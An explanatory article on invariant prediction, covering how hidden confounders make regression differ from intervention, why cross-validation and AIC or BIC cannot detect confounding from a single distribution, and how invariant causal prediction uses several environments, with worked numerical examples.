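# Invariant prediction, and why cross-validation fails with a single observational distribution

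## Prediction, intervention and hidden common causes

Invariant prediction is a group of statistical methods for finding relations between measured quantities and a target that hold across settings, such as different countries, different decades, or a system before and after someone intervenes in it. Ordinary prediction uses whatever relation fits the available data, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Analysts usually check the result by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of a dataset and scoring on the rest. Both parts come from the same setting, so a relation can score well and still fail in another setting. The subject spans statistics, machine learning, econometrics and the philosophy of causation.

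### Fitting a prediction

A survey records years of education (X) and yearly income (Y) for a few thousand adults. The joint distribution of X and Y gives the frequency of every combination of the two in the population, such as 16 years of schooling and an income of $50,000. The conditional distribution of Y given X = 16 is the distribution of income among people with 16 years of schooling. Its mean, written E[Y | X = 16], is the single guess at such a person's income that has the smallest mean squared error (the average of the squared gap between guess and truth).

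Linear regression restricts the guesses to a straight line, income = a + b × education, and picks the a and b that minimize the mean squared error on the sample. Each additional predictor, such as age or a test score, gets its own coefficient. With 200 people and 150 predictors, though, the model will fit accidents of the sample, and birth month may well seem to matter for pay. This is called overfitting, and it means that the error is low on the people in the sample but higher on new people from the same population.

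Ridge regression and the lasso counter overfitting by adding a penalty to the error. Ridge adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero. The lasso adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, which makes some exactly zero and so drops those predictors. The analyst has to choose λ, usually by cross-validation.

### Seeing and setting

Overfitting goes away with enough data. Suppose the survey is so large that sampling error is negligible, and the regression gives $4,000 of extra income per year of schooling. If a government then keeps everyone in school a year longer, will incomes rise by $4,000?

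Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength*, use education (X) and income (Y) to explain why prediction and intervention may differ. Parents' socioeconomic status may raise both. If the survey does not record it, it is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of X and Y. People with more schooling then earn more partly because of their family background, which more schooling would not change.

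The standard notation distinguishes the two cases. E[Y | X = x] is the mean income of people *seen* to have x years of education. It is a conditional mean under the observational distribution, which is the joint distribution of X and Y when nobody intervenes. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the mean income that would result if somebody *set* everyone's education to x years, so it is a mean under an interventional distribution.

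Structural equations show how the two come apart. A structural equation is a recipe for how the world produces one variable out of others. With every quantity counted from its average and income in thousands of dollars, an invented example might run:

- education = status + other influences
- income = 2 × education + 4 × status + luck

Let status and the other influences be independent, each with variance 1. Education then has variance 2, its covariance with income is 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8, and the regression slope is 8 / 2 = 4. *Setting* education removes the first equation and keeps the second, so an extra year of schooling adds only 2 to income. The causal coefficient, β, is therefore 2, while the regression coefficient, β̃, is 4. In any linear model, β̃ = β + Γ, where Γ is the part due to confounding.

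Rendsburg and colleagues derive this decomposition for many predictors at once. They point out that nobody can split β̃ into its two parts from the joint distribution of X and Y alone, even knowing that distribution exactly, so more data would not help. Statisticians say that the distribution does not identify β. In the invented example, if all the influences follow bell curves, exactly the same survey results could come from a world where schooling is worth $4,000 a year and parents are irrelevant, provided luck varies somewhat more. They could also come from a world where schooling is worth nothing and parents account for the whole association.

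The variables on the right-hand side of the equation for Y are its causal parents. (The term comes from diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and doesn't refer to the parents in the example.) A variable whose equation contains Y is a child of Y. For example, the value of a person's house is a child of income. It predicts income very well because people with high salaries buy expensive houses, but giving somebody a more expensive house would not raise their salary.

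### Environments

An environment is a setting, such as a place, a period or an experiment, with its own joint distribution of predictors X and target Y. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries, or of successive blocks of time in an economic series. He requires that a change of environment neither act directly on Y nor alter the mechanism that links X to Y. It may change the distribution of X by any amount, and ideally it does change it, because environments that hardly differ provide little information. Suppose X is schooling and Y is income. One country may subsidise universities and another may conscript its 18-year-olds, and both policies change who gets how much schooling. If one country also fixes public salaries by diploma, it changes how income depends on schooling, and the conditions fail.

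Where they hold, and there is no hidden confounder, the distribution of Y given its causal parents is the same in every environment. Bühlmann proves this by noting that once the parents are fixed, Y can vary only through the noise term in its equation, here called luck, and that the equation and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. The parents are therefore an invariant predictor, though not necessarily the only one. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the parents together with any other variables also work, as long as none of the added variables is a direct or indirect effect of Y. Adding a child of Y generally breaks the invariance. For example, what people in $500,000 houses earn depends on the local housing market, which can change without any change in what employers pay for.

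A hidden confounder complicates this. In the two equations, suppose a second country has a patchy scholarship scheme, so that the other influences on education have variance 3 instead of 1. Education then has variance 4 and covariance 12 with income, so the regression slope falls to 3. In a third country, a lottery assigns school places, so schooling no longer depends on parents and the slope is 2. An analyst would report $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000 per year of schooling in the three countries, even though an added year has the same effect on pay in all of them.

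The coefficient β stays fixed here, while the mean of income given education varies. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) states conditions for this invariance. If the hidden cause of Y has no causes within the system and nobody intervenes on it, the causal function and the distribution of the remainder are the same everywhere. In the example, the remainder is 4 × status + luck. Its distribution is the same in all three countries, but its correlation with education differs, so the slopes differ.

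An observed association usually results from several mechanisms, such as how families get their children into college, what employers pay for, and who moves away. A change in any of them can alter the association. A causal relation is just one of those mechanisms, so it changes only when something disturbs that mechanism. This is the reason to expect causal relations to hold in new settings more reliably than associations do, and the argument is much older than machine learning.

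### Autonomy in economics

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote that he thought every economist had seen simple relations fit old data surprisingly well, with fewer variables than theory calls for, and then break down on new data. He explained this with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road will yield an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. A driver can use this relation, but any change in a working part can destroy it. The laws of thermodynamics and friction keep holding after such a change, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo said the throttle relation had little "autonomy", a term he credited to a 1938 memorandum by his teacher Ragnar Frisch. He considered all the structures the economy might conceivably have, and called a relation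 more autonomous the larger the part of them in which it holds. A relation derived by combining others can never be more autonomous than the ones that went into it.

Haavelmo's banking example is closer to the problem of prediction. In the model, an interest rate above a certain "normal" level makes prices fall. Suppose that banks, to protect their liquidity, raise the rate whenever investment exceeds savings and lower it when savings exceed investment. An excess of investment over savings also drives prices up. While the banks do this, interest rates and prices rise together in the data. Someone who read that correlation as causal would advise a government to fight inflation by cutting the rate, when it should raise the rate. The fitted relation describes the period accurately but can't be used to judge a new interest policy. An economist needs knowledge of the economy, or assumptions about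 it, to decide which equation to trust, because, as Haavelmo wrote, "there is no formal method by which to establish such a conclusion."

In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces the do( ) notation to an article Haavelmo published in 1943. To predict what happens when a government holds national income at a chosen level, Haavelmo modified the equation for income and left the others as they were. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation altogether, which is the operation do( ) now denotes. In 1992, the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth were still disputing whether a structural coefficient such as β means anything, since it need not match the regression slope, and each quoted Haavelmo against the other. Pearl thinks both had a point, because the coefficient has a clear meaning as the result of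 a hypothetical experiment but none as a property of the joint distribution.

Haavelmo had met the same resistance in person. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records him suggesting that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be the value of a parameter β, rather than the expected value of y for given x. Another participant could not see the difference, and asked what the right-hand side of y = βx could be except the expected value of y given x. The objection is fair when there is no confounding. It fails in the schooling example, where βx is 2 × education but the mean income of people observed with that education is 4 × education.

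### Invariance in philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a philosophical tradition that treats causes as means of manipulating their effects. It also describes two standard objections, that the account is circular, because to manipulate something is already to cause a change in it, and that it ties causation too closely to what humans can do. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward (2000) replaced human action with a more exact notion of intervention. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a process, not necessarily involving humans, that changes X, affects Y only through X if at all, and is uncorrelated with the other causes of Y. The definition does use causal terms, as Woodward admits, but they refer to causal relations other than the one being tested, from X to Y.

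He illustrates it with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so readings predict storms. If a random number generator instead chooses the reading, and a nail through the dial holds it there, the reading no longer predicts storms, which shows that it doesn't cause them.

Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables in it. Stability under other changes is not enough. For example, the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes holds whatever the position of Mars or the air pressure in Paris, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny into the pocket does not turn the penny into a dime. A relation may therefore look stable across environments only because nothing relevant to it has changed.

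Woodward regards Haavelmo's autonomy as another name for invariance, provided the changes in question include interventions of this kind. He also insists that invariance comes in degrees. Knowing that a relation is causal therefore doesn't tell us how widely it holds. Pressing the throttle makes the car go faster, so that relation is causal, but it is fragile. A study of New Hampshire elections from 1960 to 1972 found a 22 percent higher vote for candidates whom the *Manchester Union Leader* covered more favourably than average. Woodward accepts that this may be a causal effect but doubts that it would hold for other newspapers, or even for the same one under new owners.

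*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) gives two systems of linear equations for the same four measured variables. Both imply the same statistical relations among the variables, so no sample from that distribution can distinguish them. But intervening to set the third variable changes the fourth in only one system. Woodward argues that among all the models that fit a distribution equally well, at most one is autonomous, meaning that each of its coefficients could change without affecting the others.

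Haavelmo and Woodward reason from causes to stability. Bühlmann notes that the reverse step, from observed stability to causes, received no attention until recently. Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, takes that step using data from several environments. Often an analyst has data from only one environment. The questions are then which of the many predictors that fit the data will still hold in another place or after an intervention on X, and whether data from a single distribution can ever be enough to identify them.

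## What cross-validation measures, and what one distribution hides from it

Analysts usually use cross-validation to choose among predictors that fit the data. In *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, Lei (2025) traces the idea to Larson, who noted in 1931 that people ordinarily apply a regression equation to data other than the data used to derive it.

### The procedure

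Suppose a survey has 1,000 records and the analyst wants to choose the penalty λ of a ridge regression. Ten-fold cross-validation goes like this:

1. Shuffle the records and divide them into ten folds of 100.
2. For one candidate value of λ, fit the regression on nine folds and predict Y for the 100 people in the remaining fold.
3. Repeat with each fold held out in turn. This gives 1,000 squared errors, and their average is the score for that λ.
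4. Do the same for every other candidate λ and take the one with the lowest score.
5. Fit the regression with that λ to all 1,000 records.

With as many folds as records, the procedure becomes leave-one-out cross-validation. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey described it in 1968, remarking that it "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, credits them with the first clear general statement. Mosteller and Tukey used it to assess a predictor. Stone also used it to choose one, as in step 4, and Seymour Geisser arrived at the same method independently.

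Choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error makes its error harder to assess, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. Stone addressed this with a "two-deep" analysis, which sets one record aside, makes the whole choice by cross-validation on the others, and only then scores the chosen model on that record. He preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought "has a ring of excessive confidence about it".

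### What the score estimates

For a fixed λ, a held-out record comes from the same distribution as the other records and had no influence on the fit, so its error is a fair sample of the error on a new person from that population. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the model. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) applies it to anything that produces predictions, from linear regression to neural networks. The paper defines the target as the expected loss on a held-out record when the model is fitted to a given number of other records.

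In the survey, that number is 900 rather than 1,000. More data generally make a model more accurate, so the score tends to overstate the error slightly (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). Efron and Tibshirani (1997) call cross-validation nearly unbiased but add that its estimates are often highly variable.

The score also describes the fitting method better than it describes the particular regression the analyst fitted. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) distinguish the error of the model fitted to the available data from the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that, given the values of X, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The score depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the observed Y and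 the fitted line), which in this setting carry no information about how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones. An analyst therefore can't tell from the score whether their sample happened to produce a bad fit.

The precision of a cross-validation score is also hard to estimate. The folds share training data, so their errors are correlated, and the usual formula for a confidence interval ignores this correlation. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 records and 1,000 predictors, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

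*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) proves that, for any learning rule that minimizes training error, the worst-case mean squared error of the k-fold estimate from n records is at least of order √k/n. A separate validation set of n records would reduce this error to order 1/n.

Theorists still disagree somewhat about the best number of folds. O'Connell and Speiser find that, under conditions they consider reasonable, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme. Nachum and colleagues argue that no number is best for every algorithm, and show that cross-validation works better with few folds for a rule that always predicts the most common label.

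The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the standard cross-validation procedure a heuristic that is robust in practice but has no general guarantee. Lei reviews results showing that the score approaches the true error if the algorithm is stable, meaning that its output changes little when a few training records change.

All this work assumes independent draws from one distribution. Bates and colleagues, for example, define error on a new case from the same distribution as the data. For a stable method, the problems of noise and sample size shrink as the survey grows, and the cross-validation score approaches the method's error in the surveyed population. Someone who plans to intervene may still need to know a different error.

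### Three models with the same data

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, study a linear model with many predictors and many hidden causes. With one of each, its simplest version is:

- X = Z
- Y = βX + αZ + noise

The hidden cause Z and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Because X always equals Z in the data, Y = βX + αZ + noise reduces to Y = (β + α)X + noise, so we can learn only the sum β + α from the survey. If that sum is 1, the observational distribution is the same whether only X affects Y (β = 1, α = 0), X and Z contribute equally (β = 0.5, α = 0.5), or only Z affects Y (β = 0, α = 1).

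On new draws from the observational distribution, the predictor bX has mean squared error (b − β − α)² + 1, which is (b − 1)² + 1 here.

Suppose someone intervenes and sets X at random, with the same spread of values as before but without regard to Z. Vankadara and colleagues define the interventional error this way so that only the link between X and Z changes. Z still affects Y, but X no longer gives any information about Z, so αZ acts as additional noise and the error becomes (b − β)² + α² + 1.

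| Slope b | Observational error, all three worlds | Interventional error, β = 1, α = 0 | Interventional error, β = 0.5, α = 0.5 | Interventional error, β = 0, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Cross-validation estimates the errors in the observational column, so with a reasonably large sample it picks slope 1 every time. That is the right choice for an intervention only where Z has no effect on Y. Where X and Z contribute equally, slope 1 does no better than ignoring X. Where X has no effect, slope 1 does worse, with an error of 3 compared with 2 for ignoring X.

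As in the schooling example, more data do not help, because the three scores just get closer to 1, 1.25 and 2 whichever world the data came from. More folds, repeated shuffles or a better estimate of the score's variance do not help either, because they are only ways to measure the observational column more precisely.

### What shuffling removes

Often the data do come from several environments, and the analyst discards that information in step 1. In *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, a set of slides on joint work with Martin Arjovsky, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, Bottou writes, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" People collect records at different times and places, in different experimental settings and with different biases, then shuffle them and treat them as independent draws from one distribution.

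Suppose β is still 0.5, and half the records come from a town where α = 0 and half from a town where α = 1. The regression slope is 0.5 in one town and 1.5 in the other. A predictor fitted in either town has an error of 1 there and 2 in the other town, so anyone who tested it in both towns would notice the difference.

After shuffling, about half the data in every fold comes from each town. Fitting on any nine folds gives a slope close to 1, and testing on the tenth gives an error close to 1.25. The results are similar across all ten folds, so the relation looks stable, although it holds in neither town. A slope of 1 is also twice the causal coefficient.

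Bottou's example is an image classifier for the action "giving a phone call". In ordinary photographs, a person near a phone is usually making a call, so a classifier can score well by detecting people near phones. Bottou calls such a classifier statistically correct but says it misses the point. Films also favour pictures of calls, but they include frames from just before and after a call, when the person is near the phone but not talking. The association between nearness and calling is therefore present in both sources but differs in strength, as the slopes do in the two towns. An analyst can see this difference only by keeping the photographs and film frames separate instead of shuffling them together.

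Bottou adds that when people expect such a correlation to fail in the future, the reason is often that it has already failed somewhere. In that case, the data contained evidence against the correlation before they were shuffled.

Stone's 1974 paper already mentions a split that keeps this evidence. He describes dividing a sample at random, as Larson did, and also cites criminological studies that tested a predictor on a sample taken several years after the one used to construct it. He treats both as the same kind of assessment. But a random half of the sample shows only how the predictor does on more data from the same distribution, while a sample from years later also shows whether the relation has lasted.

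### Cross-validation across distributions

Cross-validation detects overfitting but not confounding. In both cases the fitted slope equals the causal coefficient plus an error, and the error is the covariance of X with everything else that affects Y, divided by the variance of X. In a small unconfounded sample, this covariance arises by chance and differs between folds, so a slope that relies on it in the training folds does badly on the held-out fold. Under confounding, the covariance is present in the population and every fold shares it, so testing on the held-out fold doesn't reveal the error.

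A held-out sample could expose the error only if its confounding differed from that in the training data. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) wants to use ridge and lasso penalties to counter confounding, but calls cross-validation "pointless" for choosing their size. He notes in passing that adapting cross-validation to this problem would require data from different distributions. Since he assumes only one distribution, he estimates the strength of confounding by other means.

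The one-predictor example shows what he would gain from several distributions. Let β be the same in all of them, but let α be drawn independently for each, with mean 0 and variance τ². The hidden cause then raises Y in some distributions and lowers it in others. Suppose each sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

In a distribution where α has the value α₁, regression gives the slope β + α₁. Multiply it by a shrinkage factor s between 0 and 1. (Ridge regression does exactly this when there is one predictor of variance 1, with s = 1/(1 + λ).) On more data from the same distribution, the error is

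(1 − s)²(β + α₁)² + 1,

which is smallest at s = 1. Ordinary cross-validation therefore recommends no shrinkage.

Now score the same predictor on another distribution, where α has the value α₂. The regression slope there is β + α₂, so the error is

[s(β + α₁) − (β + α₂)]² + 1.

Averaged over many pairs of distributions, the cross terms vanish, because α₁ and α₂ are independent with mean 0. What remains is

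(1 − s)²β² + s²τ² + τ² + 1.

Shrinking loses some of the causal effect, which is the term (1 − s)²β². Not shrinking carries the confounding of one distribution over to the next, which is the term s²τ². The sum is smallest at

s = β²/(β² + τ²).

If we intervene on X instead, the error of the shrunken slope is [s(β + α₁) − β]² + α₁² + 1. Its average over distributions is the same expression as before, so the same s is best. In this model, scoring on a different distribution therefore measures the average interventional error exactly, without an intervention. With β = τ = 0.5, the best factor is s = 0.5 and the average error is 1.375. The average error is 1.5 if we use the full regression slope (s = 1) or ignore X (s = 0).

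The result depends on the assumptions about α, especially that its mean is 0. Suppose the hidden cause usually pushes Y in the same direction, so that α has mean 0.5, while β and τ are still 0.5. Scoring across distributions then selects s = 0.8, but the best factor under intervention is 0.4. This procedure cannot detect confounding that is common to all the distributions, just as ordinary cross-validation cannot detect any confounding.

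The number of distributions also matters, because the formula describes an average over many pairs. With only two distributions, the answer can be far off. If α happens to be 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, the slopes are 1 and 0, and s = 0 scores best. If α is 0.5 in both, the distributions are identical and s = 1 scores best. A million records from each distribution would not change either result, because the relevant sample size is the number of distributions.

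An analyst with several distributions could also pool all but one of them for fitting. With m equally large training distributions, the confounding in the pooled slope has variance τ²/m, and the best shrinkage factor rises to β²/(β² + τ²/m). For β = τ = 0.5 and m = 4, it is 0.8. As m grows, the confounding averages out and shrinkage becomes unnecessary, but this again requires α to have mean 0.

### Why AIC and BIC do not help

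Some analysts use a formula in place of repeated fitting. The commonest are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *Comparing the ability of the IAT and of the SC-IAT*, a reanalysis of psychological test data, defines as follows:

- AIC = −2 log L + 2p
- BIC = −2 log L + p log n

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, p is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of records. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. The same reanalysis describes AIC as better suited to prediction and BIC as aimed at the "true" underlying model, but that does not mean that BIC can find the causal model.

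AIC can't improve on cross-validation here, because the two are equivalent in large samples. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, scores each held-out record by the logarithm of the probability density the model gives it. If the records are a random sample from one joint distribution and the candidate model is true, the total approaches log L − p, and choosing the model with the highest total is the same as choosing the one with the lowest AIC. Stone acknowledges that his derivation is heuristic, but the two methods often agree in practice. In *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, for instance, AIC, BIC and cross-validation gave similar results for four models of brain-scan data.

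When the noise is normal, −2 log L equals n times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. For 1,000 records, fitting the slope lowers this term by about 223 compared with fixing it at 0.5, and by about 693 compared with fixing it at 0. The additional parameter adds 2 to AIC and 6.9 to BIC. In all three worlds, the fitted slope, which is close to 1, therefore gives an AIC and a BIC more than 200 points lower than either fixed slope does, and the difference grows in proportion to n.

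The causal models themselves have the same likelihood, so an analyst who compares them by AIC or BIC can separate them only by parameter count. The model with no confounding (β free, α = 0) and the model with only confounding (α free, β = 0) each have one coefficient to fit, so they tie. A model with both coefficients free has one more to fit, so its score is worse by 2 under AIC, or by log n under BIC. Either criterion would therefore reject partial confounding only because it takes one more parameter to describe. BIC's "true" model can only be true as a description of the observed distribution, which is the same in all three worlds.

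Janzing sets AIC and BIC aside for a different reason. In his analogy between overfitting and confounding, the number of independent hidden sources corresponds to the sample size. Using these criteria against confounding would therefore require knowing that number, which he considers too unrealistic to assume.

### What ordinary cross-validation still does well

Many predictions involve no intervention and no change of setting. Estimating the incomes of people the survey missed by chance requires E[Y | X = x] for that population, confounding included. Woodward's barometer is useful for forecasting storms as long as nobody tampers with the dial. For such predictions, the observational column of the table is the right one, and cross-validation estimates it for nearly any method. Lei notes that cross-validation requires only an estimator and a loss function, while many alternatives require a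 likelihood or a measure of the model's complexity.

Cross-validation is also useful in causal work when there is no hidden confounder. When β = 1 and α = 0, the observational and interventional errors are identical, so a slope that cross-validates well will also do well under intervention. With limited data and imperfect models, though, the two errors can differ even if the analyst has measured every confounder.

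Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, illustrate this with a simulated treatment that reduces deaths among very sick patients, few of whom go untreated. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts deaths better than a linear model but estimates the treatment's effect less accurately. The estimated effect is the difference between a patient's predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The forest is inaccurate for very sick patients who go untreated, but they are too few to raise its average error much.

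They then compared criteria for selecting a model on a large family of simulations and three health datasets built on real patient characteristics. Ordinary mean squared error was the worst criterion, and the R-risk was the best on average. The R-risk uses two auxiliary predictions for each patient, one of the outcome from the patient's characteristics alone and one of the chance of receiving treatment. It subtracts these predictions from the actual outcome and treatment, then scores a model on how well its estimated effect explains the remaining outcome, given the remaining treatment. In expectation, this score equals a weighted squared error of the estimated effect, plus a constant that is the same for every model.

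Both auxiliary models make ordinary predictions about the observed population, and Doutreligne and Varoquaux tune them by cross-validation. The R-risk still requires records that include every common cause of treatment and outcome.

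## Invariant prediction with data from several environments

An analyst who keeps the data from each environment separate can search for predictors whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this search into a procedure with an error guarantee, now known as invariant causal prediction.

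The procedure assumes that some set S* of the predictors satisfies the same equation in every environment:

Y = constant + β × (the predictors in S*) + noise

The noise must be independent of the predictors in S* and have the same distribution in every environment. The predictors may have any distribution. Peters and colleagues deliberately stated the assumption without mentioning causes. The causal parents of Y satisfy it when there is no hidden confounder and no environment changes the equation for Y. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the environments changed, or how.

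### Testing every set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a set of predictors, starting with the empty set, which predicts Y by its mean.
2. Test whether the regression of Y on that set has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments. Accept the set if the test finds no difference.
3. Repeat for every other set. With p predictors there are 2^p of them.
4. Return the predictors that belong to all the accepted sets.

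Step 4 is conservative because several sets may pass and we cannot tell from the data which one is S*. If S* is among the accepted sets, any predictor that belongs to all of them must belong to S*.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for step 2. The first, which goes back to the economist Gregory Chow, fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts Y in the environment left out, and compares the squared errors there with the residual variance in the fitting data. With normal noise, the ratio follows a known distribution if the set is invariant, so the test rejects the set if the ratio is unusually large in any environment. The second test, which is faster, fits one regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments.

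### An example with two environments

Let X1 be schooling, Y income and X2 the value of a person's house, all counted from their averages in invented units:

- Y = X1 + noise, where the noise has variance 1
- X2 = Y + η

There is no hidden confounder. In environment 1, X1 has variance 1 and η has variance 0.25. In environment 2, the variances are 4 and 0.5. With samples large enough to ignore sampling error, the four possible regressions are:

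| Predictors | Coefficients, environment 1 | Coefficients, environment 2 | Residual variance, environment 1 | Residual variance, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 0.222 | 0.455 |
| X1, X2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.333 |

In environment 1, Y has variance 2, X2 has variance 2.25, and their covariance is 2. Regressing Y on X2 alone therefore gives a slope of 2 / 2.25 and a residual variance of 2 − 2² / 2.25. Only {X1} has the same slope and residual variance in both environments, so the procedure returns X1.

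The slopes for X2 are so close that a test of slopes alone would need a very large sample to detect the difference. If η had variance 0.625 in environment 2, the slopes would be identical, but the residual variance would still more than double. The test therefore has to cover both the slopes and the residual variance.

Cross-validation gives a different answer. On shuffled records from both environments, the error is about 0.34 for X2 and 1 for X1. Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, which fits on all environments but one and scores on the one left out, doesn't change the ranking. The X2 predictor fitted in environment 1 has an error of 0.46 in environment 2, and the one fitted in environment 2 has an error of 0.22 in environment 1. That is about as good as a predictor fitted on the spot. X1 has an error of 1 each time. (The two predictors together do slightly better than X2 alone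 under either scheme.)

### Low error elsewhere is not invariance

Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation and the Chow test use the same held-out errors, but cross-validation compares them across predictors, while the Chow test compares each one with the same predictor's residual variance in the environment where it was fitted. In environment 2, the error is 0.46 for X2 and 1 for X1, so cross-validation selects X2. The Chow test rejects X2 because its error has more than doubled from 0.22 in the environment where it was fitted. The error for X1 is the same in both environments.

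The doubling matters to a forecaster, even though 0.46 is still less than 1, because it shows that the relation between X2 and Y differs between environments, and in a new environment it may differ by more. Suppose that in a third environment higher earners live in cheaper houses, so that X2 = −Y + η, with the variances of environment 1. The X2 predictor fitted in environment 1 then has an error of (1 + 0.889)² × 2 + 0.889² × 0.25 = 7.33, while the error of X1 is still 1.

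If the data include this third environment, leave-one-environment-out cross-validation also picks X1. With equally many records from each environment, the held-out error averages 4.41 for X2, 2.41 for X1 and X2 together, and 1 for X1. So this kind of cross-validation can find the invariant predictor, but here it needs an environment in which the other predictors have large errors. The invariance test needed only the smaller difference between the first two environments.

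Bühlmann describes the causal coefficients as the solution to a worst-case problem. Among all linear predictors, they have the smallest maximum error over all environments that leave the equation for Y unchanged, however much the rest changes. Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation instead minimizes the average error over the available environments. For environments much like the first two, X2 is the better predictor. With the other quantities as in environment 1, X2 predicts better than X1 until the coefficient on Y in the equation for X2 falls from 1 to about 0.41.

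*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with photographs of cows and camels. In one environment, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in another, 70% do. An invariant classifier uses body shape and ignores the background, because the link between background and animal varies. Ignoring the background is best if that link may vanish or reverse, but it wastes information wherever more than half of the animals stand on their usual background.

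### The guarantee and its proof

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test has an error rate of q, for instance 5%, then with probability at least 1 − q the procedure returns only members of S*.

The guarantee holds because the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − q. When it does, S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only predictors in S*. Mistakes about other sets don't invalidate the guarantee, because wrongly accepting a set can only remove predictors from the result.

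This is also why the procedure can run 2^p tests without the stricter threshold that testing many hypotheses normally requires. Li and Goeman (2026) show this in another way in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*. They give each predictor the largest p-value among all the sets that leave it out, and prove that the original procedure returns exactly the predictors whose value is at most the uncorrected threshold q.

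The procedure also gives a confidence interval for each coefficient. For each accepted set, the analyst uses the pooled data to compute the usual 1 − q interval for each predictor in the set, and assigns 0 to predictors outside it. The final interval for a coefficient is the union of its intervals over all accepted sets. It can miss the true coefficient only if the test rejects S* or the interval computed for S* misses. Each of these events has probability at most q, so the coverage is at least 1 − 2q. In the example, this gives a short interval around 1 for X1 and exactly 0 for X2.

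This all holds even if the environments are uninformative. If they are identical, the empty set passes the invariance test and the procedure returns no variables. The same happens with a single environment, because there is nothing to compare it with, so invariant causal prediction never identifies a cause from one observational distribution, whatever the sample size.

An analyst can sometimes make environments from a single dataset by splitting it on a variable that Y does not affect, such as one recorded earlier. For example, Peters and colleagues split American school data by distance to the nearest college. Y does not depend on such a variable given Y's parents, so the guarantee still holds. If Y is income, splitting on house value would break the guarantee, because people with valuable houses tend to have incomes that the noise has raised. Merging environments keeps the guarantee but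 makes causes harder to find.

### When the procedure finds all the causes

Now suppose that X1 has variance 1 in both environments and only the variance of η changes. Income then has the same distribution in both, with variance 2, so the empty set passes. {X1} also passes. The procedure returns the intersection of these two sets, which is empty, even though the tests correctly reject both sets that contain X2. The confidence region for the coefficient of X1 consists of 0 and an interval around 1.

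Suppose instead that the variance of X1 changes and that of η stays at 0.25. Both {X1} and {X1, X2} now pass, the latter with coefficients 0.2 and 0.8 and residual variance 0.2 in both environments. The empty set and {X2} fail. The intersection of the passing sets is {X1}, so the procedure finds the cause. This suggests that changes to a cause of Y can help identify that cause, whereas changes to an effect of Y can only rule out the effect.

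For linear systems with normal noise, Peters and colleagues give sufficient conditions for finding every parent of Y in large samples. It is enough to run a separate experiment on each variable other than Y that fixes the variable at a value different from its usual mean. It is also enough if each experiment instead changes the variance of that variable's noise. A single second environment is enough if it multiplies the noise of all these variables by independent random factors.

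Without the requirement that interventions set variables to values other than their means, the method can miss causes. For example, if Y = X1 + X2 + noise and X2 = −X1 + U, where X1 and U have the same distribution with mean 0, then the effects of X1 cancel and Y = U + noise. Setting X1 to 0 leaves this equation unchanged. Setting X2 to 0 gives Y = X1 + noise, which has the same distribution. Because the distribution of Y never changes, the empty set still passes after experiments on both causes. Statisticians usually exclude such exact cancellations by assuming faithfulness, which means that independence in the data always reflects a missing causal connection.

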